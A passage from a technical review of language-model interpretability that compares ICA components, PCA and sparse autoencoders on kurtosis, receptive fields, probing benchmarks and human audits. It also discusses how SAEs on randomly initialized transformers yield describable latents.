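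The refitting seems to have considerably reduced the number of ICA components for Gemma. Liu and Han's audit sampled 47 components from Gemma's transformer layers, and the highest index among them is 890. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so if every layer had kept 2,304 components, about six in ten of those sampled should have had an index above 890. Most of these layers probably ended up with 1,152 components or fewer.

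Liu and Han's later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, has all 2,304 components for each of the 26 layers, fitted with 50 iterations per layer. The GPT-2 fits averaged about 230 iterations. The identical counts across layers suggest fitting stopped at a preset limit. The release lists no convergence figures, so its users would have to check the stability of the components themselves.

Whether the 2023 comparison undersold ICA remains open, because Liu and Han used different models and did not compute autointerpretability scores.

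### Kurtosis of random, SAE and ICA directions

A mixture of features looks more Gaussian than the features themselves, and *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) uses this to justify searching for the least Gaussian directions. Suppose the whitened activations are a rotated set of independent sources $Z_j$, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa_j$. A unit direction with weights $w_j$ on the sources has excess kurtosis

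$$\kappa\Big(\sum_j w_j Z_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j^4\,\kappa_j$$

The squares $w_j^2$ add up to 1, so the fourth powers add up to less than 1 unless a single weight is $\pm 1$ and the rest are 0. The absolute value of the kurtosis is therefore largest when the direction picks out one source. The sign of the direction is arbitrary, so every ICA component has a positive and a negative side. The two sides can respond to different things.

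The argument needs assumptions that language models may not satisfy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that classical ICA assumes as many sources as dimensions, and that a network's features may not be independent. If superposition is real, the first assumption fails. Whether ICA finds anything useful in a language model therefore has to be tested.

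Liu and Han measured excess kurtosis along random directions, which were near-Gaussian, and along the decoder directions of public SAEs and ICA components. In all three models, ICA components had the highest values, followed by SAE decoders and then random directions. The ICA result is expected, since ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The difference between SAE decoders and random directions is more interesting because SAE training optimizes reconstruction and sparsity, not kurtosis.

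The gap between ICA and the SAEs is harder to interpret, because a latent detects its feature with its encoder, not its decoder direction. If two equally strong features are 60 degrees apart and each has excess kurtosis 95, projecting the activations onto the first feature's direction also picks up half of the second feature's strength, which lowers the excess kurtosis to about 65. To detect the first feature, ICA projects the activations onto a direction perpendicular to the second, which keeps the full 95. An SAE's encoder can learn such a direction too, so comparing ICA with the encoders would have been fairer.

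### How much context a component needs

High kurtosis shows that a direction is unusual but not which property of the text makes it so. Liu and Han therefore introduce the effective receptive field (ERF), which measures how many tokens of context are enough to reproduce a component's response.

They first find the token where component $j$ has its largest absolute score. Every other token where the score has the same sign and is more than half as large joins the evidence set $\mathcal{E}_j$, which typically has about 20 members. For each token $t$ in a text $x$ from this set, they rerun the model on only the last $k$ tokens up to and including $t$, starting with $k=1$. A value of $k$ succeeds if the component is again among the 15 strongest at that token, with the same sign. They record the smallest $k$ that succeeds, written $\mathrm{erf}_j(x,t)$, or 11 if none up to 11 does. The ERF is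 the average:

$$\mathrm{ERF}(j) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_j|}\sum_{(x,t)\in\mathcal{E}_j}\mathrm{erf}_j(x,t)$$

A GPT-2 component that responds to the word "after" has an ERF of 1.0 and an excess kurtosis of 298. One for video-game language has an ERF of 3.2 and a kurtosis of 31, and one that tracks repetition of an earlier section header has an ERF of 7.7 and a kurtosis of 23. Most components in early layers need only one or two tokens. Components that need long contexts are often most common in the middle layers.

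In all three models, components with higher kurtosis had shorter receptive fields, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Liu and Han suggest that this explains why kurtosis and autointerpretability scores are correlated. A component with high kurtosis usually responds to one word or short phrase, so its top examples all contain that word or phrase, and a person or a language model can easily describe it. A component that depends on a whole paragraph may be just as meaningful, but its top examples don't reveal what triggers it.

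Liu and Han present this as a correlation, not a demonstrated cause. Their labelled sample, described below, is consistent with that correlation. On Qwen, annotators were highly confident in their labels for all 23 components with an ERF below 2, but for only 4 of the 11 with an ERF of 5 or more.

So a dictionary can raise its average autointerpretability score just by containing more word detectors, and some of the gap in scores between two methods may come from how local their directions are. This also matters for untrained networks, where researchers use a related measure, token distribution entropy, to separate latents that fire on one word from those that fire on many.

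The ERF needs more testing because its values depend on arbitrary choices, such as the 15-component cutoff and the limit of 11 tokens. ICA Lens lists tests of the ERF's robustness under *Future projects*.

### The human audit

Liu and Han sampled 50 converged components at random from each model, including some from the token embedding table. Because they sampled only converged components, the results don't cover unstable ones. For each component, an expert labelled the side with the strongest example.

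Besides reading top examples, the annotators wrote prompts that should activate the component and matched prompts that should not, and revised the label until it passed these tests. For the "after" component, "The puppy ran after the ball" gave a score of −22.7, the strongest of any component on that token. Replacing "after" with "through" gave +1.5, and the component ranked 21st. The video-game component scored 21.5 on a sentence about a dragon and a jungler, and 0.16 on a similarly structured sentence about leaving before dinner.

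Annotators gave 142 of the 150 components a usable label, 127 of them with high confidence. The most common type was a single word or group of related words (54 components), followed by short phrases (33). The rest included letters, sentence patterns, topics, and references to much earlier text.

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with newly written prompts and scored each label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, rejected none, and gave 112 a score of 8 or higher. The expert often made labels more specific, for example changing "Scientific research, Citation" to "scientific reference-title final period". The second expert saw the existing labels before starting, so this was not an independent second labelling.

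The annotators saw only ICA components. Liu and Han did not mix in random directions or SAE latents, and they describe no blinding. The inspection tool displayed each component's kurtosis and ERF. The audit therefore can't show how easy ICA components are to label compared with random directions or SAE latents, or whether the patterns come from training. In the BERT experiment, annotators who didn't know what they were looking at found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. Liu and Han's stricter protocol would probably reject many of those patterns, but finding out how many would require testing it on random directions.

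The published labels contain something like an accidental control. Ten of the 150 components have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, which makes them nearly as Gaussian as random directions. Annotators could not label six of these, labeled three with low confidence, and labeled only one with high confidence. Of the other 140, 126 received high-confidence labels. This is some evidence that annotators following the protocol don't find a pattern in every direction they see. But ten components is a small sample, and the annotators could see the kurtosis, which may have influenced their labels.

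### Sparse probing and PCA's standing

The benchmark tests compare ICA with SAEs directly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) already included a PCA baseline, but not an ICA one. It fitted PCA to 200 million activations and treated each component as a latent.

On autointerpretability, the SAEs clearly beat PCA components, MLP neurons and residual-stream coordinates. The test is easier than its scores make it look, because a language model judges 14 snippets per latent, 10 of them random, and would be right about 71% of the time if it always answered "doesn't fire". For comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports a score of 0.839 for a public Gemma SAE with 65,000 latents. Asking whether a latent fires also makes little sense for a PCA component, which is active on almost every token, and this may explain part of PCA's low score.

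In sparse probing, the SAEs' lead over PCA grew substantially as the classifier was given more latents, from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at concepts spread over several latents.

Liu and Han ran sparse probing on two layers of each model and gave every method the same labelled texts. For each class, such as world news, the benchmark averages each feature's activation over a text and gives the classifier the $k$ features whose averages best separate that class from the others. Because ICA and PCA scores can be negative, Liu and Han split each component with score $s$ into two features:

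$$f^+ = \max(s, 0), \qquad f^- = \max(-s, 0)$$

Without the split, positive and negative scores could cancel out when averaged over a text. Karvonen and colleagues describe no such split for their PCA baseline, so Liu and Han's baseline is probably stronger.

Besides PCA, they compared ICA with three kinds of dictionary:

- Public SAEs, including Google's Gemma Scope, with many more latents than the space has dimensions.
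- Matryoshka SAEs, whose training makes the first part of the dictionary work as a smaller dictionary on its own. Liu and Han kept only that first part, to see whether a smaller SAE would behave more like ICA.
- Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds a dictionary out of stored activation vectors without the usual gradient training.

ICA performed about as well as the public SAEs and consistently beat PCA and ITDA in all three models. It also beat the smaller Matryoshka dictionaries, but that comparison covers only layer 12 of Gemma. Liu and Han plot these results as curves and give no table of accuracies, so the size of ICA's lead over PCA is hard to state exactly.

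Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing hardly separates SAEs of different designs, sizes and sparsities, so ICA could be quite different from SAEs despite tying with them on this test. ICA's advantage over PCA is more informative. Both methods return small dictionaries from the same activations, so the advantage has to come from the directions in ICA's dictionary.

### Targeted probe perturbation

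A sparse probe shows that a few features contain information about a concept, but not whether those features carry information only about that concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests this by removing features.

TPP starts with texts divided into classes, for example biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. For each class $j$, a linear classifier, or probe, learns to recognize that class from the activations, with accuracy $A_j$. TPP then picks the $N$ latents that matter most for class $i$, sets them to zero, rebuilds the activations, and measures the new accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of every probe. The score is the average damage to the intended probe minus the average damage to the others:

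$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Suppose that removing the top "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe from 95% to 70%, and lowers the other four by 2 points on average. The dentist class then scores 0.23. If the same latents also carried general medical vocabulary, a probe for nurses would suffer too, and the score would be lower. (Karvonen and colleagues print both differences with the opposite sign, but they treat higher scores as better.)

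Liu and Han compared ICA only with public SAEs on this test. ICA was strongest when $N$ was small or medium, where removing a few components hurt the intended probe a lot and the other probes little. With large $N$, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it. On GPT-2 Small, ICA's 768 components give 1,536 sides, so removing 500 of them takes out almost a third of the dictionary, compared with about 3% for an SAE with 16,000 latents. ICA Lens' *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* gives the large share removed as the reason for the growing damage to other probes at $N=500$.

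ICA's lead is in the range where TPP is least trustworthy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports one Gemma SAE's scores over five runs with different random seeds, and how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
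| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

At 50 latents, TPP can distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differ by almost as much as the score itself. The same study used synthetic data to check whether SAEs whose directions match the true features get higher TPP scores. The rank correlation was −0.03 with 10 latents removed and 0.60 with 500. But at 500, TPP scores fell as real SAEs received more training. The study recommends against using TPP to evaluate SAEs. Liu and Han cite this warning and reasonably treat TPP as one diagnostic among several, but their intervention result is still weaker evidence than their sparse probing result.

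A high TPP score also doesn't show that a feature came from training. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialized Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the trained model, though they warn against comparing the two because probes on a random network start from much lower accuracy.

### Overlap with SAE features, and what large SAEs keep

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the public SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. They didn't set a cutoff for a match, so there is no count of matching components. Most components overlapped moderately with their closest decoder direction. The median similarity among the audited components was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, an angle of about 65 degrees. The highest values were 0.75 for GPT-2, 0.73 for Gemma and 0.68 for Qwen.

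The nearest of many thousands of directions will be fairly close by luck, so these numbers should be compared with a random baseline. The nearest of 30,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the nearest of 16,000 would have a cosine of about 0.09 in Gemma's 2,304. The typical ICA component is well above chance, but the least similar audited components, at 0.10 for GPT-2 and 0.09 for Gemma, are no closer to an SAE direction than a random direction would be.

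Liu and Han also checked whether the nearest SAE latent fires on the ICA component's strongest example, using the audited components with the lowest, median and highest cosine in each model. The latent did not fire in the three lowest-cosine cases but fired in the other six. A component and a latent can therefore respond to the same text even when their directions are far from identical. In one sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE latents mostly peaked on one token, while an ICA component for finance stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

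Large SAEs are still better for building a detailed inventory of features, because ICA's dictionary is too small. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look before training an SAE, not as a replacement for one. Under *Future projects*, ICA Lens suggests fitting ICA separately on different kinds of text to collect more components.

SAEs are also much better than PCA at reconstructing activations from a few active features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the two on nine models, allowing each method 64 coefficients per token beyond the first principal component. Even when PCA used the 64 largest components for each individual token, it left 43% of the variance unexplained on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 21% for a standard SAE. Across the nine models, PCA's error was 1.5 to 2.6 times the SAE's. The comparison leaves out ICA, which reconstructs activations exactly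 only when it has one component per dimension and keeps them all.

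## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained transformers

The baselines so far kept the trained network and replaced the dictionary. To find out how much of a dictionary comes from the text alone, researchers run the same text through an untrained transformer and train the same kind of SAE on its activations.

### The shuffled one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues ran this control in 2023 on a one-layer transformer they had trained on 100 billion tokens. They randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix. Shuffling preserves each matrix's values, so any difference between the two networks comes from how training arranged those values. They then trained an SAE on the activations of the shuffled network's 512 MLP neurons and compared its latents with those from the trained network.

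Many of the shuffled network's latents each fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as code or LaTeX, and the team could not find interpretations for these that made much sense.

Which network scored higher depended on the test. In the automated test, Anthropic's language model Claude 2 wrote a description of each latent from 49 snippets, then used it to predict the latent's activations on 60 other snippets of nine tokens each. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations over all 540 tokens. The snippets covered weak activations as well as strong ones, which makes this test stricter than one built from top-activating examples. The shuffled network's latents still had the higher median score.

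Latents that fire on one token explain this result. Bricken and colleagues called a latent "single token" if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. The shuffled network had more of these latents than the trained one, and they fired more consistently on the same token, even in their weakest examples. A description such as "the word 'nature'" is then enough to predict the latent's activations.

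The choice of test snippets also helped these latents. A third of the snippets contained the latent's strongest tokens in a different context, which is an easier test for a latent that fires on every "the" than for one that fires on "the" only in mathematical writing. Among latents that weren't single-token, the trained network scored higher than the shuffled network, which did about as badly as ordinary polysemantic neurons.

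Human ratings were higher for the trained network. An annotator gave each latent up to 14 points: 3 for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the firing tokens fit it, 3 for how well it fits the tokens that the latent makes more likely in the output, and 3 for how specific it is. The trained network's median rating was 12, while the shuffled network's ratings formed one cluster at zero and another above it. A shuffled network has no sensible effect on the output, so its latents score zero on the output criterion, and even a perfect word detector could reach only 11. This explains part of the trained network's lead, but not the cluster at zero.

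Another test used only the latents' effects on the output. Claude received a latent's description and 100 tokens, half drawn from those the latent most promotes and half random, and judged which could plausibly come next. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network's latents, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.50, or chance, for the shuffled network.

The 0.50 was predictable, since nothing in a shuffled network links the tokens that make a latent fire to the tokens it promotes. The 0.74 is more informative. SAE training uses only the MLP activations, not the network's output, so any match between a latent's description and its effect on the output must come from the network.

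Bricken and colleagues concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone supplies. They also said that the extra single-token latents fit the hypothesis that an SAE learns the features of the dataset rather than those of the transformer. Their evidence for both came from a single one-layer network with shuffled weights, so it left open what happens in deeper models.

### Five versions of each Pythia model

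Heap and colleagues posted a much larger experiment in January 2025, titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". For the version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they changed the title from a claim about SAEs to a claim about the metrics.

They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. EleutherAI, which trained these models, also published their weights at many points during training, including the very start. That allowed Heap and colleagues to compare five variants of each model:

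- The trained network.
- A network with new random weights in every layer but the trained token embeddings.
- A network with new random weights everywhere, including the embeddings.
- The "step 0" network, which has the weights Pythia actually started from.
- A control that feeds in a fresh random vector for every token, so that two occurrences of the same word have nothing in common.

Comparing the trained network with the variant that keeps its embeddings but randomizes its layers isolates what the layers learned. When the embeddings are random too, the only thing left from training is the overall scale of the weights, which Heap and colleagues copied from the trained model. The step 0 network lacks this trained scale too. In every variant except the control, a word always enters the network as the same vector.

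They trained TopK SAEs on each variant with an expansion factor of 64 and 32 active latents per token, using 100 million tokens from RedPajama-V2, a public collection of web text. Pythia-6.9B's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so each of its SAEs has 262,144 latents. They scored 100 latents from each SAE with EleutherAI's pipeline, using both fuzzing and detection.

### The description scores

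In the three smallest models, the trained and randomized networks have similar scores, which fall in later layers. Scores are also similar in Pythia-1B, but they do not generally fall in later layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the detection scores are similar too.

Heap and colleagues publish most of these scores as curves, but for Pythia-6.9B they also list individual fuzzing scores for 80 randomly sampled latents, two per variant from every fourth layer. The table gives the averages of these individual scores, as AUROCs.

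| Network | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Random throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Each entry in the two middle columns averages only eight latents, so a difference of less than about 0.1 between two entries could easily be chance. Over all layers, the trained network and the three random ones are within 0.03 of each other. The trained network does best of the four in the early layers and worst in the late layers, where one would expect the most interesting features.

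The pipeline can give a dictionary low scores, as it did for the control. The control's latents received descriptions such as "Prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions", which did not predict when the latents were active. The random networks' high scores therefore can't come from a scoring model that accepts any description of any latent. They require a network in which the same word always gets the same starting vector, and very little else. Heap and colleagues used toy models to study how random weights preserve that kind of structure.

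### Reconstruction and loss recovered

Reconstruction metrics were also similar for trained and random networks in many settings. Explained variance is meaningful for both, because it compares the SAE's output with the activations and doesn't depend on how the network uses them.

The other common metric does depend on that. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the network finish its computation, and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. They compare the damage with that from replacing the activations with zeros:

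$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the network's prediction loss in each condition. A score of 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the real activations, and 0 means it works no better than replacing them with zeros. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their main dictionary and 94.5% for one with 131,072 latents.

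Suppose a trained network has a loss of 3 normally, 11 with zeros and 3.4 with the SAE's reconstruction. The score is (11 − 3.4) / (11 − 3) = 0.95. Now take an untrained network that assigns roughly equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.82. Its normal loss might be 10.83 and its loss with zeros 10.82. If the loss with the SAE's reconstruction is 10.82, the score is 0, and if it is 10.84, the score is 2.

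The score's denominator measures how much the layer helps the network predict text. In a random network the layer doesn't help, so the denominator is near zero, and a change in the second decimal place of the loss can change the score by a large amount. The score therefore doesn't measure the SAE's quality in a random network, and comparing trained and random networks on it is meaningless.

### Token distribution entropy

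If a random network's latents mostly detect words, a useful metric would separate word detectors from latents that respond to something more general. Heap and colleagues proposed token distribution entropy for this. For latent $i$, let $p_i(t)$ be the share of its activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_t p_i(t)\,\log p_i(t)$$

A latent that fires only on "funeral" has an entropy of 0. If half of its activation falls on "funeral" and a quarter each on "burial" and "memorial", the entropy is 1.5 bits, and it keeps growing as the activation spreads over more words. The published values are all below 1, even for latents that fire on many different words, so Heap and colleagues evidently rescale the result. These are the averages for the same 80 latents:

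| Network | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Random throughout | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The trained network's latents are about as narrow as the random networks' in the early layers but far broader in the late layers. This late-layer gap is the clearest difference between trained and random networks in the experiment.

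But the control's latents fire on just as wide a range of words, because each token gets fresh noise, which leaves no word to detect. A latent that fires on many words because they have something in common gets the same entropy as one that fires on many unrelated words. High entropy is therefore a sign of abstraction only when the latent can also be described accurately.

Heap and colleagues therefore plotted each latent's entropy against its fuzzing score for several layers of Pythia-6.9B. The control's latents have high entropy and low scores, with no visible relation between the two. In the random networks, entropy and score are negatively correlated, so latents that fire on more different words tend to have worse descriptions. The trained network shows a weaker version of this correlation, and only it has a group of latents with both high entropy and high scores.

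The printed sample has the same pattern. Nine of the 16 trained latents have an entropy above 0.3, and four of those nine have a fuzzing score above 0.8. Only two of the 48 latents from the three random networks have an entropy above 0.3, and their fuzzing scores are 0.62 and 0.66. The mean scores don't show this difference because the trained network's broad latents are harder to describe, which lowers its mean. The random networks' latents are mostly word detectors, which are easy to describe, so the means end up closer together.

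Low entropy doesn't prove that a latent is trivial, however. One of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. Their token distribution entropy would be close to zero, like that of a latent that responds to every "the", although telling the contexts apart requires more than the word itself. The metric therefore probably underestimates what the trained network learned. Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary.

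### Example latents

One latent from layer 20 of the trained Pythia-6.9B fires on the beginnings of famous people's surnames, such as "Dun" in Lena Dunham and "J" in Angelina Jolie. Its description, "Initial or partial segments of personal names, specifically surnames", has a fuzzing score of 0.90, and the latent's entropy is 0.64. No single token identifies this pattern, because "Dun" and "J" share only their role in the sentence.

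One latent from layer 28 of the step 0 network has an entropy of 0 and a fuzzing score of 0.97. Its description is about the token "old" as an indication of age. It fires on "44-year-old" and "age-old", but also on the middle of the surname Bartholdy. The latent detects the token regardless of its meaning, and the explainer model added the idea of age. Fuzzing doesn't penalize this error, because anyone who knows that the token is "old" can tell which snippets have the right token marked.

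A latent can get a high fuzzing score even when its description seems wrong. One latent from the network with random weights throughout is described as "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scores 0.95. In all five of its printed examples, it fires on the letters "cou", in the French words *parcourez* and *découvrir* and the English word "couple", and none of the examples expresses gratitude. Another latent from the same network fires on "Ethel", has a description about organizations and places where people gather, and scores 0.94. The descriptions may fit other examples that Heap and colleagues didn't print. A scoring model that receives several snippets at once may also detect that the same letters recur between the marks.

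Many of the random networks' latents respond to a few unrelated words instead of one. One latent from the step 0 network scores 0.92 with a description that lists "core", "climbing", "bot" and "filtration" and links them to physical activities, artificial intelligence and processes of separation. A person would call this latent polysemantic, but the list of words is short enough to predict where it fires.

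The explainer's descriptions of the trained network's latents can be too vague. All five printed examples for one latent from layer 28 are about the company Procter & Gamble, and the latent fires on a fragment of "Procter". The explainer described it only as responding to short sequences of characters that look like fragments of words, and this description scored 0.71. A better explainer would have mentioned the company. So the fall in the trained network's late-layer scores comes at least partly from the descriptions, and a stronger explainer model might break the tie with the random networks.

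### Seeds, training data and SAE settings

A tie like this could come from badly trained SAEs, so Heap and colleagues varied the set-up:

- They repeated the evaluation of Pythia-70M with five random seeds to measure the uncertainty.
- They trained the SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and the results were qualitatively the same.
- On Pythia-160M, they tried expansion factors from 16 to 128 and between 16 and 32 active latents, and the order of the variants didn't change.

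When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only a million tokens, explained variance and loss recovered fell considerably. Autointerpretability scores fell only slightly in the earliest layers but sharply in later ones. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 2 and four active latents per token. These reconstructed the activations much worse than the default SAEs, but their autointerpretability scores were similar to those of the default SAEs on either trained or random networks.

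The last result agrees with what Cunningham and colleagues found when they varied dictionary size. The score measures how describable a typical latent is, so it doesn't measure what the dictionary leaves out.

### The claim and its limits

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average autointerpretability score doesn't show that an SAE has found features the network learned and computes with, because an SAE on a random network can get the same score. They still say that the trained network's features are more complex and abstract, especially in later layers. They want researchers to run random networks as a routine control and to develop metrics for how abstract a feature is.

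Following this recommendation takes extra compute because the baseline needs its own SAEs. For Pythia-6.9B, each variant took about 70 hours on one high-end GPU, out of 435 hours for all the final experiments. Each random network added to a study takes as much compute as the trained one, although a study that needs only one variant would avoid most of the compute that Heap and colleagues used.

The experiment covers one family of models, one dataset for training the SAEs, and the default explainer model of one pipeline. Results for the random networks may differ with other tokenizers or architectures.

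The sample of 100 latents per SAE is also small. The 16 printed scores from the trained network have a standard deviation of about 0.11. If that is typical, the average of 100 latents has a standard error of about 0.01, and two SAEs have to differ by roughly 0.03 for the gap to be clearly larger than sampling error. The sample is large enough to support the claim that the scores are similar, but a small advantage for the trained network in any given layer would be easy to miss.

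### Other tests and other models

Some tests require a trained network. RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues include in SAEBench, checks whether changing a few latents can make a model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that the city's language is French. The test starts from facts the model already gets right, and an untrained model presumably gets none right.

Another test compares SAEs with one another, without an untrained network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent reappears in an SAE trained from a different random seed.

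They train several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed. For latent $i$ of one SAE, with decoder direction $e_i$, they compute the share of the $N$ other SAEs that contain a similar direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $\hat{p}_i$ ranges from 0 (the latent never recurs) to 1 (it always recurs). Across 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, the average $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75. Many latents recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

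Like many of the latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks, the latents that don't recur often respond to fragments of words. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for the latents that nearly always recur. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing a large number of the latents that don't recur changed the model's loss only modestly, while removing a quarter as many of those that nearly always recur did much more harm.

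Latents that recur across seeds seem to matter more to the model's predictions, which a description score doesn't measure. Unstable latents may still be useful, because those of different SAEs span much the same subspace of the activations, and different seeds may just divide it up differently.

The tie that Heap and colleagues found may also depend on the method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in a transformer's raw activation dimensions, without an SAE, and runs the same search on randomly initialized copies of three models. The scores are again AUROCs, and the last column gives how many of the 175 tested features reached 0.75 in the random copy.

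| Model | Random | Trained | Features found in the random copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

Here the trained models clearly outperform the random copies. An unsupervised version of the search made 200 attempts on each random copy and found only one feature, in the copy of Mistral, which responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". *The Signs Were Always There* rejects it as incoherent, although an autointerpretability pipeline might well have accepted the list as a description. The random copies still score above 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projections. The control used one random seed per model, so it doesn't show how much the random scores vary between seeds.

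*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) follows SAE features through the published training checkpoints of Pythia models. It divides the features into token-level ones, which respond to one token, and concept-level ones, which respond to a set of tokens with related meanings. Token-level features are typically present from the first checkpoints, and many keep responding to the same token until the end of training. Concept-level features emerge gradually, some from token-level features and others from features that began as noise.

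This matches the difference in entropy between the step 0 and trained versions of Pythia-6.9B, and it narrows which features a random baseline calls into question. A token-level feature in a trained network may have existed before training, so a good description of it is weak evidence of learning. A concept-level feature that was absent from the early checkpoints is much harder to explain without training.

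## Why an untrained network yields describable features

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why latents from random copies of Pythia are about as easy to describe as those from the trained networks. One is that the input text already has sparse structure, which random layers preserve. The other is that random layers amplify sparse structure, or create it in input that had none.

An untrained network may both preserve structure from the text and create structure through its random layers. Only preservation could explain the descriptions by itself, because a description predicts where a latent fires only if the firing depends on the text. The structure that random layers create could still make the activations easier to reconstruct from a few latents, or sharpen patterns from the text.

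### What a matrix preserves

Suppose the activations entering a layer are in superposition:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ lists the strengths of $n$ features, nearly all of them zero. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by $W$ leaves the strengths $z$ unchanged. Feature $i$ now points along column $i$ of $WD$ instead of column $i$ of $D$, and the noise has covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. An SAE learns its directions from scratch, so it can find the columns of $WD$ as readily as those of $D$. The same is true for any number of matrices in a row, because their product is also a matrix.

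The argument needs $W$ to keep different sparse codes apart. If $WDz = WDz'$ for two different codes, nothing downstream can tell them apart. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives the standard sufficient condition, the restricted isometry property, under which the map roughly preserves the geometry of sparse codes. A random Gaussian matrix has this property with high probability if its output has enough dimensions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses the scale

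$$m = k \ln\frac{n}{k}$$

for $k$ active features out of $n$. With 32 active features out of 50,000, this comes to about 235 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Pythia-70M has 512 and Pythia-6.9B has 4,096, so random matrices of that size have room to spare, at least in the larger model.

The SAE also has to find the directions, which is harder than estimating strengths along known ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* cites classical results showing that the directions can be found when the data are sparse and varied enough.

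### Three features in two dimensions

A small case shows both the preservation and its failures. Put three features at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only one feature is present at a time, every data point lies on one of three rays from the origin, and an SAE with three latents can learn them. Doubling the first coordinate changes the directions to $(2, 0)$, $(-1, 0.87)$ and $(-1, -0.87)$. The angle between the second and third shrinks from 120 degrees to about 82, but the data still lie on three separate rays.

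If $W$ instead keeps the first coordinate and deletes the other, the features map to 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Features 2 and 3 become identical, so no SAE can separate them. A random square matrix almost never deletes a direction completely, though it can shrink one so much that noise hides it.

Even without $W$, the setup relies on sparsity, because the three directions sum to zero, so having all three features present at equal strength looks the same as having none.

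A ReLU applied to each coordinate leaves $d_1$ unchanged, turns $d_2$ into $(0, 0.87)$ and turns $d_3$ into $(0, 0)$, so feature 3 alone produces no output. Features 2 and 3 together give $(-1, 0)$, which also becomes zero, although feature 2 alone produces an output. The output is therefore no longer a sum of one contribution per feature.

Real layers are less likely to lose a feature because they have many hidden units. A unit with random weights and no offset outputs zero for a given feature half the time, so the chance that eight such units all output zero is 1 in 256. A ReLU's output also scales with its input, so a feature that appears alone stays on a single ray at any strength. Problems arise when several features of similar strength are present together.

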